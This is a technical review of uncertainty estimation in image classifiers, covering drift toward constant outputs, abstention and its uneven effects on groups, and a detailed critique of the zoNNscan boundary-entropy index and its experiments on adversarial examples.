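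A network may already give a low-confidence output when an input is clearly unfamiliar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report that outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises average training loss when the input is ignored. For an ordinary classifier, that output gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%, and the normalised entropy is 1.

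They tested this on eight datasets. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects, skin images from patients in other countries and product reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar a set of images was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training images. A score of 0.5 meant the two were indistinguishable, and 1 meant the classifier could always tell them apart. Outputs were generally closer to the constant solution when this score was higher.

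The result for product reviews is weaker evidence than it looks. To make the reviews less familiar, the researchers kept only those that the network had misclassified. Errors tend to have lower confidence even on familiar data, so some of the apparent drift could come from this selection. The other datasets do not have this problem.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to signals weakening as they pass through the layers. Each layer multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights and adds constants, called biases. After training, the matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, mostly those in which the training images' features lie. The features of an unfamiliar image point partly in other directions, so the product is smaller than for a training image. This reduction accumulates over several layers until the biases largely determine the output.

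Suppose a familiar image gives one of ten classes a logit lead of 6 over each of the others, so the confidence is 98%. If an unfamiliar image produces a third of the signal and the biases favour no class, the lead falls to 2 and the confidence to 45%.

The researchers checked each part of this explanation using rotated digits and noisy photographs. As the rotation or noise increased, the signal in later layers shrank, and less of each feature vector lay in the directions the weights respond to. When they replaced the features in a late layer with zeros, the remaining biases produced an output close to the constant solution. They also proved, for a simplified family of deep ReLU networks, that training favours weight matrices with almost a single dominant direction. Features that miss that direction in any layer produce a small final output.

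### Why confidence can both rise and fall

This seems to contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues, in which a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 far from the data. But the theorem is about making an input larger, whereas rotation, blur and most noise change its pattern. In a ReLU network without biases, the two effects separate exactly:

logit gap = size of the input × response to its direction

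Kang and colleagues observed the response falling, but their proof covers only inputs of length at most 1, whereas the theorem is about inputs whose size grows without limit. If an unfamiliar image's pattern produces a tenth of the usual response, the gap is 0.6 instead of 6. With ten classes and the other nine tied, the confidence is 17%. Multiplying every pixel by ten restores the gap to 6 and the confidence to 98%.

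*Exactness at Inference* reconciles the findings differently, by arguing that softmax outputs and normalisation layers are bounded while the raw outputs of other networks are not. The point about softmax does not help with classifiers, because Hein and colleagues' theorem is already about softmax confidence. Normalisation is more relevant. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single layer normalisation keeps the outputs of an infinitely wide network bounded however far the input is from the data. But Kang and colleagues found similar shrinkage in networks with and without normalisation, so normalisation limits the effect of an input's magnitude but does not explain why the response to unfamiliar patterns weakens.

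The drift is also only a tendency. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was less confident on noise than on ordinary test images, but its confidence was still far above 10%. Kang and colleagues describe two exceptions. Adversarial digits produced larger features than the originals and pushed outputs further from the constant solution, probably because the attack aligns the features with the network's weights. In a network that estimates age from faces, blur caused the expected drift, but scattered bright and dark pixels had the opposite effect. The network gave higher ages as this noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

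An attacker can therefore avoid the drift by searching for a pattern that the network responds to strongly. The objection is stronger for accidental changes such as blur, because ordinary confidence may fall without a separate detector.

Kang and colleagues use the drift to make a network abstain. The network predicts the reward for each option, which is 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If it ignored its input, its best prediction for each of ten equally common classes would be (1 − 9 × 4) / 10 = −3.5. The reward for abstaining would still be 0, so a network whose predictions drift towards these values will abstain. The rewards correspond to Chow's rule with c = 0.2, because answering has a positive expected reward only when the probability of being correct is above 80%.

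On four datasets, this network abstained more often as images became less familiar. It scored about as well as an ordinary classifier on familiar images and increasingly better on less familiar ones. But this comparison does not show that abstention must be part of training, because the ordinary classifier had no confidence threshold and so never abstained. The researchers also added a threshold to an ordinary classifier after training and used its performance as an upper limit. They adjusted that classifier's confidence using the unfamiliar test data, which an engineer would not normally have in advance.

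### What the data leave undetermined

A more basic objection is that a score computed from a trained classifier measures the wrong thing. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty about an image is not the same as the image coming from another distribution. A classifier of cats and dogs may be confident about an aeroplane that has features that distinguish cats from dogs, and uncertain about an ordinary cat. Distance in feature space has a similar fault, because a familiar kind of image can have unusual features. The researchers find that larger models, more data and training on outliers do not remove the mismatch.

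However, an input's origin does not always matter when deciding whether to abstain. Uncertainty about an ordinary cat is a good reason to withhold an answer. The aeroplane is the failure, because the classifier is confident and wrong about it. The objection is therefore stronger against claims to detect out-of-distribution inputs than against abstention as a way to reduce errors.

*Exactness at Inference* goes further and argues that a model generalises outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. For example, a ReLU network can fit x² closely between −3 and 3, but beyond 3 it continues in a nearly straight line with a slope of about 6, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27 instead of 36. The same kind of network extrapolates |x| almost perfectly, because that function has two straight pieces and the training data cover both.

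According to the argument against adding abstention afterwards, whether the data settle a question depends on the hypothesis class, the set of functions one is willing to consider. The same examples can leave an answer open if any smooth curve is possible, but fix it if the curve must be a sine wave. An uncertainty estimator attached to a fitted network uses the network's outputs or distances between inputs. Neither shows which hypothesis class is right, so the estimator cannot identify which questions the data have settled.

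The paper tests this with its ring-patterned function, sin(x² + y²), which repeats whenever the squared distance from the origin grows by 2π. The 1,200 training points lie in a quarter-ring between distances of 1 and 2.2, and the test points lie between 2.2 and 4. A test point at a distance of 3 has a squared distance of 9. Subtracting 2π gives 2.72, which corresponds to a distance of 1.65, within the training range. A test point at a distance of 2.5 has no such match, although it is much closer to the training data.

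The same calculation gives the share of matched points. The squared distances run from 1 to 4.84 in training, a length of 3.84, and from 4.84 to 16 in the test, a length of 11.16. The test range contains one complete copy of the training range and part of a second, which adds 2.43. Together they cover 56.2% of the test range, and the measured share of matched test points was 56.3%.

A program that searched through formulas recovered sin(x² + y²) from the training points and calculated the matched values with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶. Six neural networks trained on the same points had an average error of 4.43 on the matched points and 4.21 on the others. Always answering 0 would give an error of at most 1, because the function stays between −1 and 1. The spread of the networks' predictions was only about a quarter of their error in both groups. A distance rule abstained on both groups, which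 the paper counts as a mistake for the 56.3%.

That conclusion depends on the hypothesis class too. If any smooth function is possible, the training data settle none of the distant points. If the function repeats every 2π but can otherwise have any shape, they settle 56.3%. If the function must be the recovered formula, they settle all of them. The training data cover less than one cycle, and the program could find a repeating formula because its designers included sine among its building blocks.

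When the researchers removed sine, the program chose a wrong formula that still led the alternatives by enough to pass the test for a clear winner. The only warning was a poor fit to the training points. A poor fit is easy to recognise when the data contain no noise and an exact formula exists, but nobody has such a formula for classifying photographs.

The argument also does not rule out approximate abstention based on error rates. The networks were badly wrong on both groups of distant points, so anyone relying on them would have benefited from abstaining on both. The 56.3% were false abstentions only for someone who already had the formula. Chow's rule depends on how likely this particular model is to be right, and a score can help estimate that without identifying everything the data determine. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network, for example, confidence was usually higher for correct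 answers than for errors.

Another experiment in *Exactness at Inference* is more damaging to statistical abstention. A group of ordinary ReLU networks was trained to learn 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. At distances outside the training range, their average error was 2.42, but their disagreement was only 9% of that. They extrapolated in similar straight lines and so gave similar wrong answers. A rule that abstains when networks disagree could miss these errors, and testing it on data like the training data would not reveal the problem.

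The paper acknowledges that its criterion is not a theorem and limits its claims about diverging outputs to networks that predict unbounded numbers without normalisation. Its argument, applied to classifiers, shows that an added score cannot be guaranteed to separate answerable from unanswerable inputs. Experiments are needed to show how often such a score helps.

### Who receives an answer

Attackers can force abstention and operators can use it dishonestly, but it has drawbacks even when nobody abuses it. *Exactness at Inference* notes that a system that abstains will sometimes withhold a correct answer, and that abstaining is useful only if the surrounding system can act on "unknown". A hospital can send a difficult X-ray to a radiologist, for example, but this takes time.

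Abstention can also benefit some groups more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard classifiers on five datasets containing misleading correlations. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then performs poorly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

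The researchers made the classifiers abstain when confidence was low, then measured the accuracy of the remaining answers for each group. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often did not benefit:

- In MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy for the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered half the inputs. For the next-worst group, it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.
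- In CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more often.
- On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, accuracy for the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues define a margin for each input. The margin is the classifier's confidence, rescaled so that 50% becomes 0, with a positive sign for correct answers and a negative sign for errors. A confidence threshold removes inputs whose margins are close to zero, whether positive or negative. They prove that if a group's margins follow a bell curve, or any symmetric distribution that meets a similar condition, raising the threshold increases accuracy on the group's remaining inputs when the group's initial accuracy is above 50% and decreases it when initial accuracy is below 50%.

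In the following example, a large group's margins average 1 and a small group's average −0.25. Both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier abstains when the margin is between −1 and 1, which for two classes means its confidence is below 88%.

| | Large group (90% of inputs) | Small group (10%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 84% | 40% | 80% |
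| Accuracy with abstention | 96% | 32% | 91% |
| Coverage | 52% | 33% | 50% |

With abstention, the small group receives fewer answers, and a larger share of them are wrong. For this group, confident answers are less likely to be correct than hesitant ones. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this and think that abstention had worked well.

Under the theorem, a group above 50% can still fall behind the others. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a reference that gave the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers but chose them at random without regard to group. The classifiers did worse than this reference on the worst group. The results were similar when the researchers estimated confidence by running the network several times with some of its units randomly switched off.

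Training the classifier to minimise the error of the worst-performing group, rather than the average error, reduced the problem. The groups then had similar accuracy before any abstention, and abstaining improved accuracy for the worst group as well, although small gaps remained on two datasets. This method requires group labels during training, which engineers do not always have. The result also means that adding a threshold may be the wrong place to start if a classifier already performs badly on some groups.

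These experiments used confidence, not distance from the training data. A distance rule could create a different disparity by refusing to make predictions for people whom the training data represent poorly, such as the 50-year-old Hispanic patient in the hull example. Ziomek and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a network estimates age from photographs of people whose ethnic groups are missing from its training set. They make the extrapolation more stable so that the network can still give an estimate. A strict distance rule might leave these users without an estimate, although an unchecked network might give them a poor one.

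## The zoNNscan index: how boundary entropy is defined, computed and tested

Plots of the class regions around an input can show how a network's output changes nearby, unlike confidence or a distance score, but somebody has to look at each plot. Jaouen and Le Merrer proposed the zoNNscan index as a single number that a program could calculate for each input while a classifier is in use.

### An average over a region

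Let M(u) be the network's output probabilities for an input u, and let H be normalised entropy. For a region Z of input space, the index is the expected entropy at a point U drawn uniformly at random from Z:

zoNNscan(Z) = E[H(M(U))] = (1 / volume of Z) × ∫ H(M(u)) du, integrated over Z

The index is 1 if the network gives every class the same probability throughout the region. It is 0 if the network is completely certain at every point, even if it predicts different classes at different points, so the average can miss nearby classes.

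The same intermediate value can mean different things on datasets with different numbers of classes. If two classes tie at 50% everywhere in the region, the index is the logarithm of 2 to base C, where C is the number of classes. That is 0.30 for ten classes but 0.10 for a thousand.

Z can be any region with a volume. To inspect an input X, Jaouen and Le Merrer use a cube centred on X, in which each pixel may differ from its original value by at most r. They call the cube a ball of radius r because they measure the distance between two images by the largest change in any pixel. Many threat models place the same kind of per-pixel limit on an attacker.

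They also clip the cube so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. With r = 0.1, a pixel at 0.4 can take any value from 0.3 to 0.5, but a black pixel, at 0, can only take values from 0 to 0.1. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so the images in the clipped cube have slightly lighter backgrounds than the original.

### Estimating the index by sampling

Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a real network, because the cube contains far too many possible images. Jaouen and Le Merrer therefore estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, which means averaging over randomly chosen points:

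1. Draw a random value for each pixel, uniformly from the range that the clipped cube allows.
2. Run the network on the resulting image.
3. Calculate the normalised entropy of the output probabilities.
4. Repeat this k times and average the k entropies.

In the following example, a network has three classes and the procedure draws four points around an input. The logarithms are to base 3.

| Sampled point | Class A | Class B | Class C | Normalised entropy |
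|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

The estimated index is (0.10 + 0.34 + 0.63 + 0.73) / 4 = 0.45. The third point lies on the decision boundary between A and B, and the fourth is on the far side of it.

If the procedure averaged the four outputs before taking the entropy, the result would be higher, at 0.69, because different points favour different classes. The index does not count this disagreement between points as uncertainty.

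The procedure needs only the network's output probabilities. Le Merrer's undated talk *Decision boundaries & security related questions (for classifiers)* discusses the index from the perspective of an outside observer who can send inputs to a classifier but cannot see its weights. Such an observer could calculate the index for a commercial prediction service if the service returned probabilities and not just the winning class.

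### Sampling error and cost

The preprint gives no error bound, but one follows from the fact that entropy stays between 0 and 1. If X is a random quantity in that range with mean μ, then X² is never larger than X, so

variance of X = E[X²] − μ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ) ≤ 1/4

The standard deviation is therefore at most 0.5, and the standard error of an average of k independent samples is at most 0.5 / √k. Jaouen and Le Merrer use k = 10,000 in most of their experiments, so the standard error is at most 0.005. Hoeffding's inequality for averages of bounded quantities also puts the probability of an error above 0.02 at less than 0.07%.

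Neither bound depends on the number of pixels. Each sample contributes one number between 0 and 1 whatever the image size, so 10,000 samples estimate the average as well for a large photograph as for a small digit. Samples that estimate the average precisely can still miss some of the classes in the cube.

Four samples are far too few. The entropies in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the estimate of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.14.

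Computing the index takes one run of the network per sample, so checking a single image with k = 10,000 takes 10,000 times as much computation as classifying it. Using 100 samples would take a hundredth of that computation and give a standard error of at most 0.05, which may be enough when the index is far from the operator's threshold.

### What the radius controls

At r = 0 the cube shrinks to the input, and the index is the entropy of the network's prediction. As r grows, the samples include larger random changes to the image. At r = 1 the clipped cube is the entire input space, whatever image is at its centre. Every input then has the same index, so the index describes only the network.

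A random point in the entire space is an image of uniform noise, so the index at r = 1 measures how the network behaves on noise. The finding that "8" dominates on MNIST and "truck" on CIFAR-10 is based on the average probability of each class at this radius. Jaouen and Le Merrer interpret these averages as estimates of how much of the space each class occupies, but the two quantities can differ. A class with a probability of 30% at every point, ahead of nine others at about 8% each, would occupy the whole space but have an average probability of only 30%.

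Jaouen and Le Merrer varied r around two pairs of images. The first pair was a handwritten 6 and an altered version that the network classified as a 0. At r = 0, the network classified the original as a 6 with about 90% confidence, and the index was about 0.2. The index rose sharply as r increased, and they describe the uncertainty as critical from r = 0.25 upwards. The altered version had a high index at every radius, including r = 0.

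The second pair was a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship and an altered version that the network classified as a cat. The attack changed each pixel by 0.008, or about 2 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The index was twice as high for the altered photograph as for the original.

Large radii are less useful for distinguishing these images, because the index for the ordinary 6 also becomes high. Jaouen and Le Merrer suggest that how the index changes with r could be informative, since a sharp rise indicates the distance at which the network becomes uncertain. In their larger experiments, though, they used a single radius of 0.025, about 6 of the 255 steps. They do not explain this choice or report results for other values.

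### Adversarial examples

The larger experiments used three MNIST networks from the examples that come with Keras, a neural network library. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a fully connected network, the CNN is a convolutional network that detects local patterns, and the IRNN is a recurrent network that processes its input as a sequence. Jaouen and Le Merrer measured the index around each of 500 test images, altered the images with the fast gradient method, and measured it again. They also compared 1,000 test images with 182 images on which the networks disagreed. The table gives the average index for each set.

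| Network | 500 test images | 500 adversarial examples | 1,000 test images | 182 images with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.3499 | 0.8986 | 0.3709 | 0.6857 |
| CNN | 0.3462 | 0.9613 | 0.3457 | 0.6564 |
| IRNN | 0.2399 | 0.5254 | 0.2403 | 0.2989 |

On all three networks, the average was more than twice as high for adversarial examples. Sampling error can't account for this, since it is at most 0.005 for a single image and smaller for an average over 500 images.

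Jaouen and Le Merrer attribute the result to how close adversarial examples lie to a decision boundary. An adversarial example differs only slightly from the original image, so it should lie near the edge of the original class, and some of the sampled points should fall back into that class.

This explanation does not fully account for the averages of 0.90 and 0.96. A point where only two classes compete has an entropy of at most 0.30, so the network must have spread its probability over many digits. For ten classes, an average entropy of 0.96 requires an average confidence of about 25% or less. The corresponding limits are 35% for the MLP's adversarial examples and 72% for the IRNN's. At least the MLP and the CNN, then, had on average little confidence in any one digit for these images.

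Many adversarial examples are not like this, including the ones that Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified with full confidence. The fast gradient method is not designed to produce high confidence in any particular wrong class. Stronger attacks can continue until the network assigns nearly full confidence to a wrong class, but Jaouen and Le Merrer did not test the index on these attacks.

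They also do not say how large the change was for the 500 adversarial examples, or how many of them the network misclassified. If the change was 0.2 per pixel, as in their example of the 6, it was eight times the radius of the cube in which they measured the index. That cube, centred on the altered image, would not contain the original, but it could still contain other points that the network classifies correctly.

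The average index of about 0.35 for ordinary digits is also surprising. It means that the MLP and the CNN were at most 84% confident on average in the cubes around those digits, which seems low for networks that agreed on more than 98% of the test images. Their confidence may have been unusually low even on the unchanged images, or tiny random changes may have reduced it sharply. Measuring the index at r = 0 would have shown which.

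### Images on which networks disagree

The second comparison concerns inputs that different networks classify differently, which Jaouen and Le Merrer call corner cases. They took the idea from research on self-driving cars, where disagreement between networks had exposed wrong decisions. The three MNIST networks disagreed on 182 of the 10,000 test images. At least one network must be wrong about each of these images, but not necessarily the one whose index is being measured.

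The average index was almost twice as high for these images as for ordinary ones on the MLP and the CNN, but only 0.06 higher on the IRNN. The distributions also overlapped more than they did for adversarial examples.

Jaouen and Le Merrer see the benefit of the index as finding these inputs with a single network. An engineer who has all three networks can find them by running all three, which takes three predictions per image instead of 10,000. The index would be more useful to someone with access to only one network, such as a customer of a prediction service.

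Disagreements are also rare, which makes false alarms a problem. Suppose a threshold on the index flagged 80% of the images with disagreement and 10% of the others. It would flag 146 of the 182 images with disagreement and 982 of the other 9,818, so the networks would have disagreed on only 13% of the flagged images.

### Watermarked networks

The last experiment uses the index to measure a change in the network instead of a problem with an input. The owner of a network can watermark it to recognise stolen copies. In the method that Jaouen and Le Merrer tested, the owner chooses a secret set of images, called a key, half of which are adversarial examples. The owner then trains the network a little more to classify the adversarial examples correctly, which shifts the decision boundaries around them. If the owner later suspects that someone has copied the network, they can send the key images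 to the suspected copy and check whether it gives the expected answers.

Jaouen and Le Merrer watermarked all three networks with keys of 100 images. They calculated the index 100 times for each key image, with 1,000 samples each time, both before and after watermarking. The distributions differed significantly on every network. They conclude that the owner must keep the key secret, because the change is detectable around the key images.

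The test does not show that the watermark caused the change. Additional training on 100 ordinary images might also shift the index, and the experiment did not include that comparison. Repeated calculations for the same image differ only through sampling error, so 10,000 values from 100 images contain much less information than 10,000 values from different images. If the researchers treated all 10,000 as independent, even a tiny shift would have looked significant.

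### How many inputs the index would catch

Jaouen and Le Merrer applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to all three sets of results. The test checks whether two groups of values could have come from the same distribution. It finds the threshold where the share of values above it differs most between the groups, then calculates how likely a gap at least that large would be if both came from the same distribution. That probability was below 0.001 every time.

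This shows that the distributions differ, but not that the index is a good detector. With 500 values in each set, a gap of about 12 percentage points is enough to reach a probability of 0.001. The index would pass the test even if a threshold that flagged 12% of ordinary images caught only 25% of adversarial examples.

The averages in the table are more informative. The average of any score between 0 and 1 equals the share of values above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. So if one set's average is 0.55 higher than another's, its share must be at least 55 percentage points higher at some threshold. The table's averages therefore imply a gap at the best threshold of at least 55 points for the MLP's adversarial examples, 62 for the CNN's and 29 for the IRNN's. For the images with disagreement, they imply a gap of at least 31 points on the MLP and the CNN, but only 6 on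 the IRNN, where the significance test gives a higher minimum of about 16.

The index therefore separated these adversarial examples from ordinary images on the MLP and the CNN. But the gap alone does not determine how useful a detector would be. A gap of 55 points could mean catching 60% of attacks with false alarms on 5% of ordinary images, or catching 95% with false alarms on 40%. An operator would probably accept only the first. The preprint plots the distributions but does not report the share of attacks caught at any given false-alarm rate.

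Jaouen and Le Merrer cite a 1947 article by Mann and Whitney for the test, but that article introduced a different test. The Mann-Whitney statistic would have been easier to interpret, because dividing it by the number of possible pairs gives the share of pairs in which the adversarial example has a higher index than the ordinary image. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the same kind of figure for confidence.

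### Is the region necessary?

The most important missing comparison is with the entropy of a single prediction, which is the index at r = 0. *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (2018) gives the same formula for normalised entropy and describes it as a widely used measure of a network's uncertainty. If the entropy of one prediction separates adversarial examples from ordinary images as well as the index does, the other 9,999 predictions per image are unnecessary.

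It might have done so here. The adversarial 0 already had a high index at r = 0, so an operator could have flagged it without sampling any neighbours. The averages for the 500 adversarial examples also imply that the network had low confidence in their immediate surroundings, and a network that is so uncertain throughout a tiny cube is probably uncertain at its centre.

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) had already found that such images can often be distinguished from natural ones by their softmax output alone. If an attack stops once the wrong class reaches a probability of about 50%, the network is less confident than it usually is on natural images. The attacker can avoid this by also requiring a typical softmax output, but must then alter the image more visibly.

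*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) points out that plain entropy is also high for harmlessly ambiguous images, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, which would set off false alarms. Attacks also tend to reduce entropy, because raising one class's probability lowers the rest. Averaging entropy over a region might help if a confident adversarial example had uncertain neighbours, as the idea of inspecting its surroundings would suggest. The experiments do not test this, because they used images that were already uncertain.

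Jaouen and Le Merrer also did not test an attacker who knows about the index. Entropy changes smoothly with the output probabilities, so an attacker with full access to the network can work out which pixel changes would lower the index. The attacker could then search for a misclassified image with a low index. Each step of this search might need only a few dozen sampled points, since a rough estimate of the direction is often enough.

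All the averages and significance tests also come from one dataset, MNIST, and the only evidence from colour photographs is the single ship image. The radius of 0.025 may not suit other datasets, because an attack on CIFAR-10 can succeed with a change of 0.008, less than a third of that radius.

### Intended use and later work

Le Merrer describes the index as "a score for input safety" that could trigger further checks when it reaches a critical value. A check might involve asking a person or running a second network, and the original answer could still stand afterwards. Jaouen and Le Merrer do not propose abstaining whenever the index is high.

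An abstention rule based on the index would need a threshold, and the results suggest that each network would need its own. A threshold of 0.6 is well below the average index for adversarial examples on the MLP and the CNN but above the average on the IRNN. The index also does not estimate the probability of error, so Chow's rule does not apply to it directly. An engineer would first have to measure how often the network errs at each value of the index, using labelled images like those the network will receive in practice.

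The paper changed between the preprint and its publication. Le Merrer, in *Publications*, lists it under the Monte Carlo Search workshop at IJCAI 2020, a large artificial intelligence conference, and the proceedings appeared in 2021. In the preprint's abstract, Jaouen and Le Merrer promise four applications and report significantly higher values for adversarial examples and corner cases. In the published abstract, they promise three applications, mention only corner cases as a motivating problem and don't claim significantly higher values. The figures for adversarial examples given here come from the preprint and may not have passed the workshop's review.

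The preprint suggests trojan detection as a further application for future work. A trojan is a hidden change to a network that makes it misbehave on inputs chosen by an attacker. *TamperNN* (2019), a later paper co-written by Le Merrer, addresses this problem with specially made inputs called markers, whose classification is likely to change if someone tampers with the network. Its experiments cover trojans, watermarking, compression and additional training, and the networks tested include MNIST classifiers and five large public image classifiers.

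No independent replication of the zoNNscan experiments appears to have been published. Jaouen and Le Merrer released their code, and the networks and images are small enough for an ordinary computer, so other researchers could easily repeat the tests with stronger attacks and with r = 0 as a baseline.

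## What boundary entropy detects and what it misses

The zoNNscan index is high when a network's predictions are uncertain across much of the region around an input. A nearby decision boundary is one possible cause, but a boundary can also cut through the region and barely raise the index. The worked numbers for this case, for high dimensions, and for inputs far from the data come from the definition of the index and some simple assumptions, not from published experiments.

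### Hesitation and disagreement

Suppose a network with two classes gives class A a probability of 99% in one half of a region and gives class B a probability of 99% in the other half. The normalised entropy at every point is

−(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.08

The index is therefore 0.08, close to its minimum. Averaging the outputs first gives each class 50%, and the entropy of that average is 1, the maximum. Moving the input at random within the region would have an even chance of changing the network's answer, but the low index would make the input look safe.

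The difference between the two numbers is a standard quantity in information theory. Let U be a random position in the region, and let Y be a class drawn at random using the network's output probabilities at that position. Then

entropy of the average output = average entropy + I(U; Y)

Here I(U; Y) is the mutual information between position and class, or how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about the class. It is 0.92 in this example. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if the output is the same throughout the region. The index is the average entropy alone, so it omits the mutual information, which reflects changes of class across the region.

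How much a boundary raises the index depends on how steeply the logits change across it. Suppose a flat boundary runs through the middle of a region, and the difference between the two logits rises steadily from −5 on one side to 5 on the other. The index is then 0.46. If we multiply the network's logits by ten, the difference rises from −50 to 50 and the index falls to about 0.05, even though the boundary stays in the same place and every input is classified as before. A threshold on the index that suits one network may therefore be useless for another with larger logits.

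An engineer could calculate the index and the entropy of the average output from the same samples, with no extra runs of the network. Even together, they can miss an adversarial example. Suppose the example lies in a narrow pocket of the wrong class, where the network assigns 95% of the surrounding samples to the original class and gives one class a probability of 1 at every point. The index is then 0, and the entropy of the average output is only 0.29 for two classes. The clearest warning is that the network classifies the input differently from nearly all its neighbours, but neither entropy uses the class assigned to the input itself.

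### Random samples rarely cross a nearby boundary

Jaouen and Le Merrer's main experiments used a radius of 0.025 on images with 784 pixels. Ignoring clipping for now, each pixel changes by a random amount between −0.025 and 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.025/√3, or about 0.014. The whole change has a Euclidean length of about √784 × 0.014, or 0.40. But in any single direction chosen beforehand, the changes to different pixels mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the movement is only 0.014.

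Now suppose a flat boundary lies at a distance of 0.1. A sample must move about seven standard deviations towards the boundary to cross it. The probability of this is below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for any direction, so the chance that any of 10,000 samples crosses is less than one in a million. Each sample travels about four times the distance to the boundary, but almost all of that movement is parallel to it.

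An attacker could reach the boundary easily. If the shortest path to it involves all pixels equally, changing each one by 0.1/28, or 0.0036, is enough. That is about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, and a seventh of the maximum change the cube allows. The farthest point of the cube in such a direction is √(3d) times as far away as a typical sample, where d is the number of dimensions. This ratio is about 48 for MNIST and 672 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 pixel values. The average entropy therefore becomes less informative about the worst point as the number of dimensions grows.

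The samples also move so little towards the boundary that the relative probabilities the network assigns to the two classes hardly change. In this case, the index is close to the entropy of the original prediction, and the 10,000 extra runs add almost no information.

Clipping is an exception because it makes each black pixel lighter by 0.0125 on average. In an image with 600 black pixels, these shifts together move the samples 0.31 towards a lighter background, with a standard deviation of only 0.007. Almost every sample would cross a flat boundary at a distance of 0.1 in that direction, but the samples would still miss boundaries in most other directions. On MNIST, the index therefore partly measures how the network responds to slightly grey backgrounds.

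### Confident regions far from the data

A low index can also mean that the input is far from the training data. When a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem, its entropy approaches 0. In the earlier two-class example with a logit gap of 0.2α, the normalised entropy is 0.99 at α = 1, 0.53 at α = 10 and 0.0007 at α = 50.

Averaging over a cube does not prevent this. Once the whole cube is inside the last region the input enters as it grows, the logit gap varies across the cube by a fixed amount, however far out the cube is. The gap at the centre keeps growing, so every point in the cube eventually has a confidence close to 1. The index would then be lowest where the training data give the least support for an answer.

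*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) also argues that some regions are unknown to a network even though its confidence there is certain to be high. Its measure combines an input's distance from the decision boundaries with its distance from the convex hulls of the training examples, both calculated from the network's last hidden layer. An input is least ambiguous if it is inside the hull of its class and far from every boundary. Boundary entropy addresses distance from the boundaries but not whether the input is inside the hull.

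### Why unfamiliar images often land near a boundary

Entropy works moderately well for recognising unfamiliar images, which it could not do if they usually landed in confident regions. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) try to explain why it works in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They measure performance by AUROC, the share of pairs in which an unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. Random guessing would give 50%. Softmax confidence has reached 75% to 99% in published tests, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points.

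Their explanation concerns the last hidden layer, where the network represents each image as a list of features z. Each class i has a weight vector wᵢ, and its logit is

wᵢ · z = length of wᵢ × length of z × cos(angle between them)

Suppose an engineer sets an entropy threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Roughly speaking, an unfamiliar image will exceed the threshold only if its features are closer to a decision boundary than those of 95% of familiar images. Pearce and colleagues argue that two tendencies of trained networks often place unfamiliar images that close to a boundary.

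In trained networks, the weight vectors that determine the class boundaries have similar lengths and point in evenly spaced directions. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is about −1/(K − 1), so with three classes the angle is about 120 degrees. Pearce and colleagues prove that this arrangement minimises the training loss under simplifying assumptions, and that it also enlarges the low-confidence region near the boundaries.

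One experiment varied the arrangement of the weight vectors in a small network trained on three of the MNIST digits. The vectors were either fixed in one of several arrangements or free to change during training, and pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset served as the unfamiliar images. Accuracy on the digits was about 99.5% in every case, but entropy identified the clothing well only when the vectors were evenly spaced or free to change. Networks with the same accuracy on ordinary images can therefore differ greatly in how well they detect unfamiliar ones.

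The other tendency resembles the weakening of unfamiliar signals that Kang and colleagues found. Deep networks filter out whatever does not help to distinguish the training classes, so an unfamiliar image usually has a shorter feature vector, or one that does not point clearly towards any class. Pearce and colleagues combine the two tendencies in a simplified formula:

confidence = 1 / [1 + (K − 1) × exp(−s × (1/(K − 1) + m))]

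Here s is the length of the feature vector, and m is the cosine of its angle to the nearest weight vector. For ten classes with s = 10 and m = 0.9, the confidence is 99.96%. Halving s reduces it to 95%, as does lowering m to 0.4. Doing both reduces it to 59%.

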